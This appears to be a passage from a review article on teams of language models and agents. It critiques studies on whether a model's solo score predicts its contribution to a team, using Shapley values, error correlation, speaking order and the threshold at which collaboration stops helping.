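Here n is the number of models in the pool and v(S) is the score of a group S. The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include model i, including the empty one. The second bracket is what model i adds when it joins S, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three models, this weight is 1/3 for joining an empty team, 1/6 for joining each of the other two models alone, and 1/3 for joining both. Model A adds 80 problems to an empty team, none to B, 60 to C, and none to B and C together:

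φ for A = 1/3 × 80 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 60 + 1/3 × 0 = 36.7

| Model | Solved alone | Lost if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 36.7 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 36.7 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 16.7 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's 90 problems. They rank the models in the same order as the solo scores, while the removal figures rank them in the opposite order. Two studies of the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether models with higher solo scores contribute more, depending on which measure they used.

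The removal figures are more useful to someone who already runs this team and wants to drop one model. The best choice is A or B, but dropping both would leave the team solving 60 fewer problems. If the other models on the team aren't yet known, the Shapley values are more useful.

Feng and colleagues treat the Shapley value as the true measure but use the removal shortcut, because scoring each group means running a whole multi-model system on a full test set. For a pool of n models, the shortcut needs n + 1 scores instead of 2ⁿ. This saves little in a pool of three, where it needs four scores instead of eight.

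They checked the shortcut on one pool of four models, with four datasets and four ways of combining the models. Across the 64 comparisons, its correlation with the exact Shapley value was 0.66 and its rank correlation was 0.42, so their description of it as "tracking the exact value closely" is generous. Even a solo score that ranked the models perfectly by exact Shapley value would have had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the shortcut. The shortcut was also lower than the exact value in nearly every case, as we would expect if the remaining models compensate for the missing one.

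### Fifteen comparisons and almost no relationship

The study covers five pools of models, and each team contains only models from one pool.

| Pool | Models | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 4 | Versions of Qwen2.5 7B for general instructions, mathematics, code and long documents |
| Academic models | 8 | Research models, each trained for a different task |
| Open, 8–30 billion parameters | 7 | Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and three others |
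| Open, over 100 billion | 4 | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Proprietary | 3 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 |

Feng and colleagues combined the models in 12 ways, which they sort into three families. Routing methods assign each question, or each part of an answer, to one model. In agentic methods, the models exchange text. In a debate, for example, each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own. Training methods adjust the models or a component that merges their answers.

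The 12 datasets include science questions, mathematics, programming, cultural knowledge and requests that a model should refuse. Programs score all the answers, so the results don't depend on a model's judgment. A model's solo score comes from the same questions that the team answers, which should make it a better predictor than a general leaderboard score.

Feng and colleagues tested five pools of models with three families of methods, and in 12 of the 15 settings they found no statistically significant relationship between a model's solo score and its contribution. In the other three, the rank correlation was at most 0.29. Two of these were in the training family, with correlations of 0.29 for the specialists and 0.10 for the academic models. No pool showed a significant relationship under routing, and the three pools of general-purpose models showed none under any family of methods.

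The teams often beat single models, so the lack of a relationship isn't simply because working together never helped. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 ways of combining models, including 11 of these 12, on pools of three small models. The combinations did better than the models without collaboration in 61% of settings. In the newer study, full teams scored an average of 11.5 points higher than teams with one member missing. But this average uses only the dataset and method with the largest gain for each pool and subject, so a typical gain is smaller.

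### Strong models often fail on the same questions

In the invented example, A and B contribute nothing because they are redundant, even though neither works badly with others. The correlation between solo score and contribution could be low among real models for the same reason, if the stronger models tend to solve and miss the same problems.

There is good evidence that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so accurate models can't score high on it merely by agreeing on the right answers.

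Copies of one model share even more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had several copies interpret the same teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. If three copies are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). The copies failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent, partly because some teammates were hard for every model to interpret. After allowing for this, three copies of Opus 5.5 were still all wrong 1.66 times as often as expected, while Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess. This remaining excess was larger for more accurate models and disappeared in groups of different models.

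A model's value also depends on what information the system already has. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that language models' forecasts were useful when they corrected errors in market and crowd forecasts. The models' corrections were smaller when more people had taken part, probably because the crowd already had most of the relevant information. A model that forecast better on its own didn't necessarily improve the combined forecast.

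If redundancy matters this much, choosing models with different errors should produce better teams. In the *MoCo* experiments, Feng and colleagues compared teams of eight, ranging from eight copies of one model to eight different models. Results improved steadily as the number of different models increased. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared equally capable teams drawn from 38 models. Teams whose members produced less similar text settled on the same wrong answer less often.

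Teams also lose some good answers by handling them badly, and the removal figures can't separate that problem from redundancy. In a separate experiment by Feng and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 27B worked with three larger models, and the team got about 5% of questions wrong that Qwen had answered correctly alone. In one chemistry question, Qwen chose a wrong option and the other three models chose the right one, but the component that merged their answers adopted Qwen's. A perfect router would have picked one of the three correct answers.

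### Solo scores can still help pick a team

*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) tested both considerations at once. It selected teams of three from 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions without talking to each other, and a simple program trained on practice questions combined their answers.

To measure how far two models' errors overlap, the study used Yule's Q, which depends on how many questions both get right, both get wrong, or only one gets right:

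Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

Q is 1 for models A and B in the example above, since they solve the same problems. Of the 100 problems, A and C both solve 20, only A solves 60, only C solves 10, and neither solves the other 10. Their Q is (200 − 600) / (200 + 600) = −0.5, so C is more likely to solve a problem that A misses than one that A solves. The selection method favoured teams whose models had a low average Q and assigned different probabilities to the answer options, but it gave much more weight to solo accuracy.

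| How the team was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 71.9% |
| Highest solo accuracy | 74.7% |
| Solo accuracy and different errors | 75.5% |

Choosing a team by solo accuracy alone gains 2.8 of the 3.6 points over a random team, and also considering the models' errors adds the other 0.8. In the invented example, A and B have the highest solo scores but make the worst pair. Together they solve 80 problems, while either of them with C solves 90. Real models evidently overlap less than A and B in the problems they solve, at least in this size class.

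This finding is compatible with the 12 non-significant results, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A team of strong models can have a high score even if removing any one of them would barely lower it. Solo scores are therefore a sensible place to start when choosing a whole team, but they are much less useful for deciding which member an existing team could do without.

### Why these pools make a relationship hard to find

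The design of the compositional study may also hide a real relationship. The proprietary pool has only three models, all of them strong, so their solo scores can't differ by much on many tasks. Suppose that each extra point of solo score adds 0.2 points to a model's contribution, and that contributions vary by another 5 points for unrelated reasons. The correlation then depends on how widely the solo scores vary (their standard deviation, s):

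r = 0.2s / √((0.2s)² + 5²)

When the spread of solo scores in a pool (s) is 20 points, the correlation is 0.62. When s is 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.12, even though each extra solo point adds the same amount to the team in both pools. Feng and colleagues suggest that solo scores are least informative for capable general-purpose models, but that pattern could also arise because the models in those pools have similar scores.

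More test results don't solve this problem. The proprietary pool can provide up to 144 data points per family of methods (three models, 12 datasets and four methods), but all of them describe the same three models. On any single dataset, two unrelated rankings of three models match exactly one time in six.

Each correlation also combines datasets of very different difficulty, which can hide a relationship that holds within every one of them. Here is an invented case with two models:

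| Dataset | Model | Solo score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | X | 92 | 1 |
| Easy | Y | 90 | 0 |
| Hard | X | 50 | 10 |
| Hard | Y | 40 | 5 |

X scores higher than Y on both datasets and contributes more on both. Yet the rank correlation between score and contribution over all four rows is −0.6, because both models score higher on the easier dataset, where the team has less to gain. Calculating the correlation separately for each dataset and method, then averaging the results, would avoid this.

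The significance test has a related weakness. Feng and colleagues describe it as shuffling values within each model, which leaves every model's average solo score and average contribution unchanged. If one model scored higher alone and contributed more than another on every dataset, much of that relationship would remain after the shuffling, and the test could miss it. The 12 non-significant results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about whether better models contribute more.

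Chance variation lowers the correlations further. The study used 99 GPQA Diamond questions. If removing a model switched 20 of the team's answers between right and wrong at random, the score would typically move by about 4.5 points (√20 questions out of 99), even if the model's true contribution were zero. Running the experiment twice would show how much chance affects the results. If a model's contribution in the first run barely predicted its contribution in the second, no solo score could predict it well either.

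Small differences in solo scores are still a poor reason to prefer one of three leading models as a teammate. But none of the five pools combines a 7-billion-parameter model with a proprietary one, so the study can't show that a weak model would contribute as much as a strong one.

### A stronger partner in the maze

In the maze test, each agent sees half the map. We can measure an agent's contribution by replacing it with a different model, but not by removing it, because the other agent would be left with half a map. Davidson and colleagues paired gpt-4.1-mini with seven other models, in both speaking orders and with at least 50 runs each. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini reach a weighted outcome of 0.39.

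| Partner | Partner with its own copy | With gpt-4.1-mini, partner opens | With gpt-4.1-mini, which opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| grok-3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Models that do well with a copy of themselves also tend to do well with gpt-4.1-mini. The rank correlation is 0.86 when we average the two speaking orders, but this covers only seven partners. Solo maze scores would be much less useful for predicting how well a model does in a mixed team. Both o3 and gpt-4.1-mini can solve the mazes alone, but replacing one of two copies of gpt-4.1-mini with o3 raises the outcome from 0.39 to 0.62 or 0.77, depending on which model speaks first.

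A mixed pair usually does no better than two copies of its stronger member. Davidson and colleagues published results in both orders for 33 mixed pairs. Averaged over the two orders, only three pairs did better, and none by more than 0.03. They found this surprising because both agents must agree to every step, so the stronger one could veto a bad move. However, it may not recognise a bad move if its partner has misdescribed the half of the map that it can't see.

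A mixed pair can score lower than its weaker model does with a copy of itself. Pairs of grok-3 and gpt-4.1-mini scored only 0.16 when gpt-4.1-mini opened and never solved a maze, although each model does better when paired with its own copy.

A stronger model can also be the worse partner. When paired with gemini-2.5-flash-lite, gemini-2.5-flash averages 0.66 over the two orders, while the stronger gemini-2.5-pro averages 0.56. Davidson and colleagues point to gemini-2.5-pro's short messages, which weaker models apparently couldn't follow, though its own copies could. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with several other models than with a copy of itself, partly because its copies tended to get stuck asking each other to confirm the last move.

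Mixed pairs also disagree more. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model, after adjusting for strength and developer. Disagreement can be useful when one agent is wrong. In one run, gemini-2.5-flash wrongly rejected a move that grok-3-mini had proposed. grok-3-mini went over the map again and asked for agreement, and gemini-2.5-flash corrected its mistake.

### Who speaks first

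All seven partners in the table did better with gpt-4.1-mini when the partner wrote the first message. Of the 33 mixed pairs, 25 scored higher when the stronger model opened, six scored higher when the weaker one did, and two scored the same either way. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but the overall pattern is clear. Two of the six exceptions involve gemini-2.5-pro, which writes short messages.

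The likely reason is that the first message sets the style of the conversation. In one run that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 still proposed a coordinate system, but it planned only the next step, as its partner had, instead of trying to establish the whole map as it does when it goes first. Similarly, the weaker model adopts o3's conventions when o3 goes first.

Davidson and colleagues used this to test what they call relay inference, in which one model starts a conversation and another takes over. In one version, o3 and a weak model talked for two, four, six or eight turns before a second copy of the weak model replaced o3. In the other, two copies of the weak model started the conversation and o3 later replaced one of them. They ran both versions at least 100 times for each switching point, with gpt-4.1-mini and with gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the weak model.

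A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weak models. o3 had seen only half the map at that point, so it couldn't have given them the solution. The message mostly gave them a shared way of naming cells and a clear starting position. o3 helped less the longer the weak models had talked before it joined. If o3 is expensive, a user could therefore get much of the benefit by paying for only the opening message, which would work better than saving o3 for when a conversation goes wrong.

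A team's score can also depend on which model starts, which makes it harder to assign each model a single contribution. In the maze, o3 and gpt-4.1-mini together score 0.77 or 0.62 depending on which one starts, a difference large enough to change which partner looks best. The formulas above account only for which models are in the team.

### Do mixed pairs end up closer to the stronger model?

Sun and colleagues tested mixed pairs on their 32 puzzles with divided information, pairing each strong model with gpt-4.1-nano as the weak partner. Two copies of gpt-4.1-nano score 0.352. The midpoint in the table is the average of that score and the score of two copies of the strong model.

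| Strong partner | With its own copy | Midpoint | Mixed pair, strong model opens | Mixed pair, gpt-4.1-nano opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.932 | 0.642 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.611 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

All six results are above the midpoint, so the mixed pairs are closer to the stronger model, or "pulled towards" it, as Sun and colleagues describe them. But the three strong models differ by 0.13 when paired with their own copies and by less than 0.01 when paired with gpt-4.1-nano (averaging the two orders). gpt-5 is clearly the best of the three with itself, yet it adds no more to gpt-4.1-nano than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. Once a partner is good enough, the weak model seems to determine how much better the pair can get.

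Sun and colleagues also calculate Shapley values for these pairs, using each model's score with its own copy as its solo score. They report that in every pair, each member's share is below its solo score. This was inevitable, because both shares fall short whenever the pair scores less than the sum of the two solo scores. Those sums range from 1.15 to 1.28, and no pair can score above 1.

In the maze, too, a mixed pair usually scored below two copies of its stronger member. But mixed pairs didn't generally score closer to the stronger member than to the weaker one. Of the 33 mixed pairs, 16 scored above the midpoint and 16 below it, and the position of the last depends on which of two published results we use. Mixed pairs may tend to score closer to the stronger member only when that member is very strong. Ten of the 12 pairs that include gpt-5, grok-4, grok-3-mini or o3 scored above the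 midpoint, compared with six of the other 21. That would fit the puzzle results, where all three partners were strong, but we found this pattern after the fact, so it needs a new test.

The studies also differ on speaking order. On the puzzles, order made almost no difference for two of the pairs, and the pair with gpt-5 did slightly better when the weak model spoke first. Only 11 of the 32 puzzles are spatial, and a careful first message may matter less when the agents don't have to agree on coordinates.

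The puzzle study covers too few pairs to settle either point. Sun and colleagues tested only three of the 55 mixed pairs that their 11 models could form, and all three included the same weak model. They call the result an "existence proof" of the pattern. They didn't pair two strong models, the combination that someone with a large budget would most want to know about.

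## Does the benefit of teamwork shrink as single models get stronger?

A model that can do a whole job alone may not need teammates. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), the broadest comparison of single agents and teams, concludes that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising agents.

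In the study, stronger models make higher-scoring teams, so solo ability predicts the team score. But the team's advantage over a single copy of the same model tends to shrink as that single copy gets better.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked through tasks alone and in teams of copies. An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describes the teams in detail. Each had three workers, organised in one of four ways:

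- In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator (a fourth copy of the model) divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the workers debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message each other.

| Design | Tasks solved | Turns | Error amplification | Failed tasks, relative to single agent |
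|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Error amplification is an estimate, based on the logs, of how much extra work the agents' mistakes cause. It is highest in independent teams, where workers' answers go into the final answer unchecked. An orchestrator catches many of these mistakes. In centralized teams, agents lost track of an earlier fact 8.3% of the time, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had more coordination problems, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job (12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams).

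Independent teams failed 18% more often than single agents, and the other three designs failed about as often as single agents (last column, calculated from the share of tasks solved). The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often.

The study describes computing budgets as equal, at an average of 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per attempt. But centralized teams solved about as many tasks as single agents with less than a third as many successes per token, which suggests they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes their failure to do better than single agents more striking.

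### Stronger models make stronger teams but gain less

Both results appear on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real problems in published software. The team column is the average of the four designs, calculated from the scores in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The index is Artificial Analysis's composite capability index, partly re-created for models the company had not scored.

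| Model | Index | Single agent | Average team | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 5% | 31.3% | +26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68 | 40% | 43.8% | +3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 65% | 60.0% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 15% | 30.0% | +15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 50% | 38.8% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 70% | 52.5% | −17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75 | 80% | 72.5% | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 70% | 45.0% | −25.0 |
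| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 75% | 66.3% | −8.7 |

Within each company, a higher index always goes with a higher team score. Only the three models that solved less than 45% of the tasks alone gained from teamwork. But the index works poorly across companies. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 both have an index of 47, but one solved 15% of the tasks alone and the other 70%. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per design, so any one score could easily be off by 20 points.

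The study tests both results with one regression over all 260 combinations. Leaving out most of its terms, it looks like this:

score = … + 0.126 · I + 0.250 · P + 0.040 · N − 0.236 · P · N

I is the capability index, P is the single agent's score, and N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The positive coefficient of I means that stronger models score higher. Adding agents changes the score by 0.040 − 0.236 · P for each unit of N, which is zero when

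P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

standard deviations above the average. The study converts this to a single-agent score of about 45%. Below that point more agents help, and above it they hurt.

The threshold is imprecise. The 95% interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and this uncertainty alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The threshold probably also depends on the choice of benchmarks. It fell close to the average single-agent score because teams did about as well as single agents over the whole study (−0.3% on average), and a different mix of tasks could move it.

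The 260 combinations also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent. Correcting for this raises the p-value of the P · N term, which produces the threshold, from 0.004 to 0.105. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* calls the threshold effect its most robust finding and gives a corrected p-value of 0.004. But that p-value is for the coefficient of P (0.250), which only shows that benchmarks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

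The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in scores that were not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the capability index, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. So most of the regression's predictive power comes from the strength of the model and the kind of task, and the coordination terms add very little.

Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. They report that it was right in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. Both benchmarks are among the six used in the regression, so this is not a fully independent test. The test also compares the single agent with the best of the four teams, and with only 20 tasks, one of the four will often look good by luck. If the single agent is compared with the average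 of the four teams instead, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases, and in the other three it predicted a gain that did not appear.

### Is there simply less room to improve?

A team can improve on a single agent that solves 90% of its tasks by at most ten percentage points, so some decline in the benefit is inevitable as single agents get stronger. But if a team only fixed the single agent's failures, its advantage would shrink towards zero and never become negative. A team that does worse than the single agent must also fail at tasks the agent would have solved alone.

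Suppose that a team solves a share f of the tasks the single agent fails, and fails a share b of the tasks the single agent solves. Then

gain = f · (1 − P) − b · P

where P is now simply the single agent's success rate. With f = 0.18 and b = 0.22, a single agent that solves 20% of tasks gains 10 points from becoming a team (14.4 − 4.4). One that solves 80% loses 14 points (3.6 − 17.6). The gain is zero at P = f / (f + b) = 45%.

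In this example, stronger models are no worse at coordinating than weaker ones. They fix the same share of failures and break the same share of successes, but they have fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. A threshold near 45% is therefore no evidence that stronger models make worse teammates. To show that, a study would have to report f and b separately and find that f falls or b rises as models improve. There is also no reason to expect the same threshold everywhere, because it depends on f and b, which vary with the task and how the team works.

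Chance produces some of the decline too. If a single agent has an unlucky run, its score is too low and the team's gain looks too large. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that this creates a falling line even when the true gain is the same for every model:

measured slope = λ · β − (1 − λ)

β is the true slope, and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences instead of luck. On 20 tasks, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 11 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, λ is 0.76, and the measured slope is −0.24 even when β is zero. With 100 tasks, it would be only −0.06. The validation on 20-task benchmarks is therefore where this problem is worst. It can't account for the largest differences, such as GPT-5 nano's rise from 5% to 31.3%.

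### Similar scores alone, very different gains

The kind of task matters far more than the threshold suggests. The next table shows changes relative to the single agent's score, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best team | Change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | −35% to +9.2% |
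| WorkBench | office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70.0% to −39.1% |

Single agents solved about a third of the tasks on three of these benchmarks. The best team improved on that by 80.8% in finance, 9.2% in web research and 1.7% on the command line. A single-agent score below 45% is therefore a poor predictor of how much a team would add. WorkBench is an exception to the threshold, since decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents, which scored well above 45%.

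*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* attributes these differences to how well the work divides. For a question about a merger, one agent can follow news and regulators while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, in that order. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up part of the team's budget.

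The same study tested its regression on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. All three have an index of 75, higher than any model used to fit the regression. GPT-5.2 solved 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The regression had correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out combinations of the original models, but for each of the three new models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best.

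Gemini 3 Flash therefore gained 14 points from its best team on web research but nothing on SWE-bench Verified, where the team only matched its solo score of 80%. Its general capability was the same in both cases, but it could already do more of the SWE-bench Verified work alone. If developers keep giving better models harder work, single agents may stay below the threshold and teams may remain useful.

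### Agents that serve customers

None of these six benchmarks involves a user. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, in about 7,950 conversations. The customer revealed information bit by bit, so a team couldn't divide up the work in advance. Each team was made up of copies of one model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that used the company's database and a third that advised on policy. They tested six models, and 13 combinations of model and company passed the basic technical checks.

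The single agent did better than the team in 12 of the 13 combinations and tied in the other. The table shows five of the 13. In the main analysis, the team was 28 points worse on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44 points. Yang and Shi normally capped the team's spending at a multiple of what the single agent typically used, but lifted the cap for three combinations.

| Company and model | Single agent | Team | Gain (points) | Gain without the cap |
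|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 | +0.7 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Telecom, GPT-5 mini | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11.3 | not tested |
| Telecom, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 10.7% | −80.7 | not tested |

The 45% rule predicted the direction correctly in ten of the 12 clear cases. All ten were above the threshold, where always predicting that a single agent does better would have been just as accurate. Only the two telecom cases in the first two rows were clearly below the threshold, and the rule wrongly predicted a gain in both. Two cases are little evidence, and neither involves a generally weak model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved about 78% of the airline and shop tasks, so its low telecom score reflects the difficulty of that setting.

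Yang and Shi also tested whether the gain declines by measuring each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks, which avoids the problem with luck. They estimated a slope of −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so the benefit of teamwork might fall steeply with ability or not fall at all.

The size of the losses reflects this particular team's setup as much as teamwork itself. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist or used the wrong labels. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. Giving the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with that change. Conversations that ran out of budget account for 74% of the average loss. Without a budget cap,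 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

Another test suggests that dividing the work caused much of the team's shortfall. One agent planned and reviewed each action as the team did, under the same cap, but in a single conversation. Using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved 36.0% of telecom tasks, about the same as the ordinary single agent and three times as many as the team. But this agent could see the tool definitions, so part of the difference from the team may come from hiding the tools rather than dividing the work.

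The result may also depend on the simulated customer. When a different model played the customer, GPT-5 nano's airline team beat the single agent by 10 points. This was the only clear gain in the study, and it occurred near the threshold, where the rule predicts little difference.

### Two programmers on one codebase

*CooperBench* (2026) gives two agents different features to add to the same software, in more than 600 tasks. The agents can build their features separately and talk while they work, but their changes may conflict. Pairs succeeded 30% less often on average than one agent that built both features, and they did worse at every level of difficulty. This resembles the collaboration gap from the split-information puzzles, although here neither agent starts with half the facts hidden.

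The strongest agents may lose more from working in pairs. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, senior author Diyi Yang says the best ones lose "nearly half their capability" in pairs. That would fit the pattern on SWE-bench Verified, but a remark about the best agents and an average over all agents are not enough to establish a trend.

Yang concludes that social intelligence, not coding skill, is the bottleneck. The drop shows that coding skill is not enough. But even a good communicator would be at some disadvantage in a pair, because each member has to learn about the other's half of the changes from messages, while an agent that builds both features sees all of them. The average loss on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, at 2% to 15%, perhaps because those teams worked on one problem and did not have to fit two sets of changes together.

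### Tasks designed for several agents

A single agent is a less natural alternative to a team when a task requires being in several places at once. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game with 100 tasks, each capped at 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, miners collect ore, a smelter turns it into iron bars and smiths forge the weapons. The agents have different skills and starting points, and coordinate only by chat.

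| Model | Tasks completed | Causal contribution | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 0.320 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 0.294 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 0.206 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 0.125 | 7.5 |

Causal contribution is the share of all actions that helped the team succeed, as judged by a language model working backwards from the result. Unlike marginal contribution, it describes the team as a whole. A failed task counts as zero, so models that fail more often automatically score lower. Dividing each figure by the model's success rate gives the share of useful actions in successful runs, which is about 0.63 for DeepSeek R1-70B and 0.62 for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek's team succeeded much less often, but it was no more wasteful when it did succeed.

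DeepSeek R1-70B appears to be an older Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1. Its last place shows that training on long reasoning does not guarantee good teamwork. The result can't show whether such training does harm, because the model is also the oldest of the four and there is no result for the same Llama model without the reasoning training. One visible weakness was that its agents started talking late. They sent their first message in round five on average, while the other models' agents started in the first or second round.

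Shu and colleagues also gave all of a team's roles and equipment to a single Gemini 3 Flash agent, which completed 28.6% of tasks. That equals ten out of 35, so the figure probably comes from the 35-task subset they used for other checks, on which the full team completed 54.3%. Teamwork clearly helped a strong model in this game, and the model's solo score was below 45%. But each agent gets one action per round, so a team of ten can take ten times as many actions before time runs out. Agents that could not talk to each other completed only 22.9%, fewer than the single agent, so the extra actions did not help without communication.

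*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of a newer model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, in a survival game. Agents gather wood, stone and rarer materials and craft the tools they need to progress. Rarer materials are worth more points, but several agents have to collect them together. The clock keeps running while agents think or talk. The table shows average scores over five runs.

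| Model and team size | No communication | One leader | Discussion in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | 146.8 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4, three agents | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, six agents | 86.8 | 141.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4, six agents | 691.4 | 230.4 | 34.6 |

The larger model's teams scored higher in every column, usually by a wide margin. Its agents moved on to tools and valuable materials, while the mini agents often kept collecting wood. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' first result, that better models make better teams.

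The table is less informative about the second result because even the teams without communication had three or six agents, so it measures the benefit of talking rather than of having a team. Yang and colleagues suggest that a leader can help weaker models but slows down the strongest one. The six-agent mini team scored 63% higher with a leader, but its results varied so much that this could be chance. The three-agent mini team's score fell 73% with a leader, slightly more than the 67% drop for GPT-5.4. The best support for their view is Llama-4-Scout, a weaker open model whose six-agent team rose from 32.6 to 50.8 with a leader, with much less variation.

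Time spent talking explains only part of GPT-5.4's loss. With a leader, its three agents completed 32% fewer steps and scored about half as much per step.

A weak leader caused a different problem. GPT-5.4-mini often assigned jobs to workers that lacked the necessary tools. On web research, however, the workers' strength seemed to matter more than the leader's. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leading copies of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 42% of questions correctly, compared with 37% when they swapped roles. The OpenAI and Google teams showed the same pattern, though by only two and five points. A leader can waste a worker's time by sending it to mine iron without a pickaxe, but it can hardly assign an impossible job when dividing up a web search.

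## When models are trained to score higher alone, do they cooperate better?

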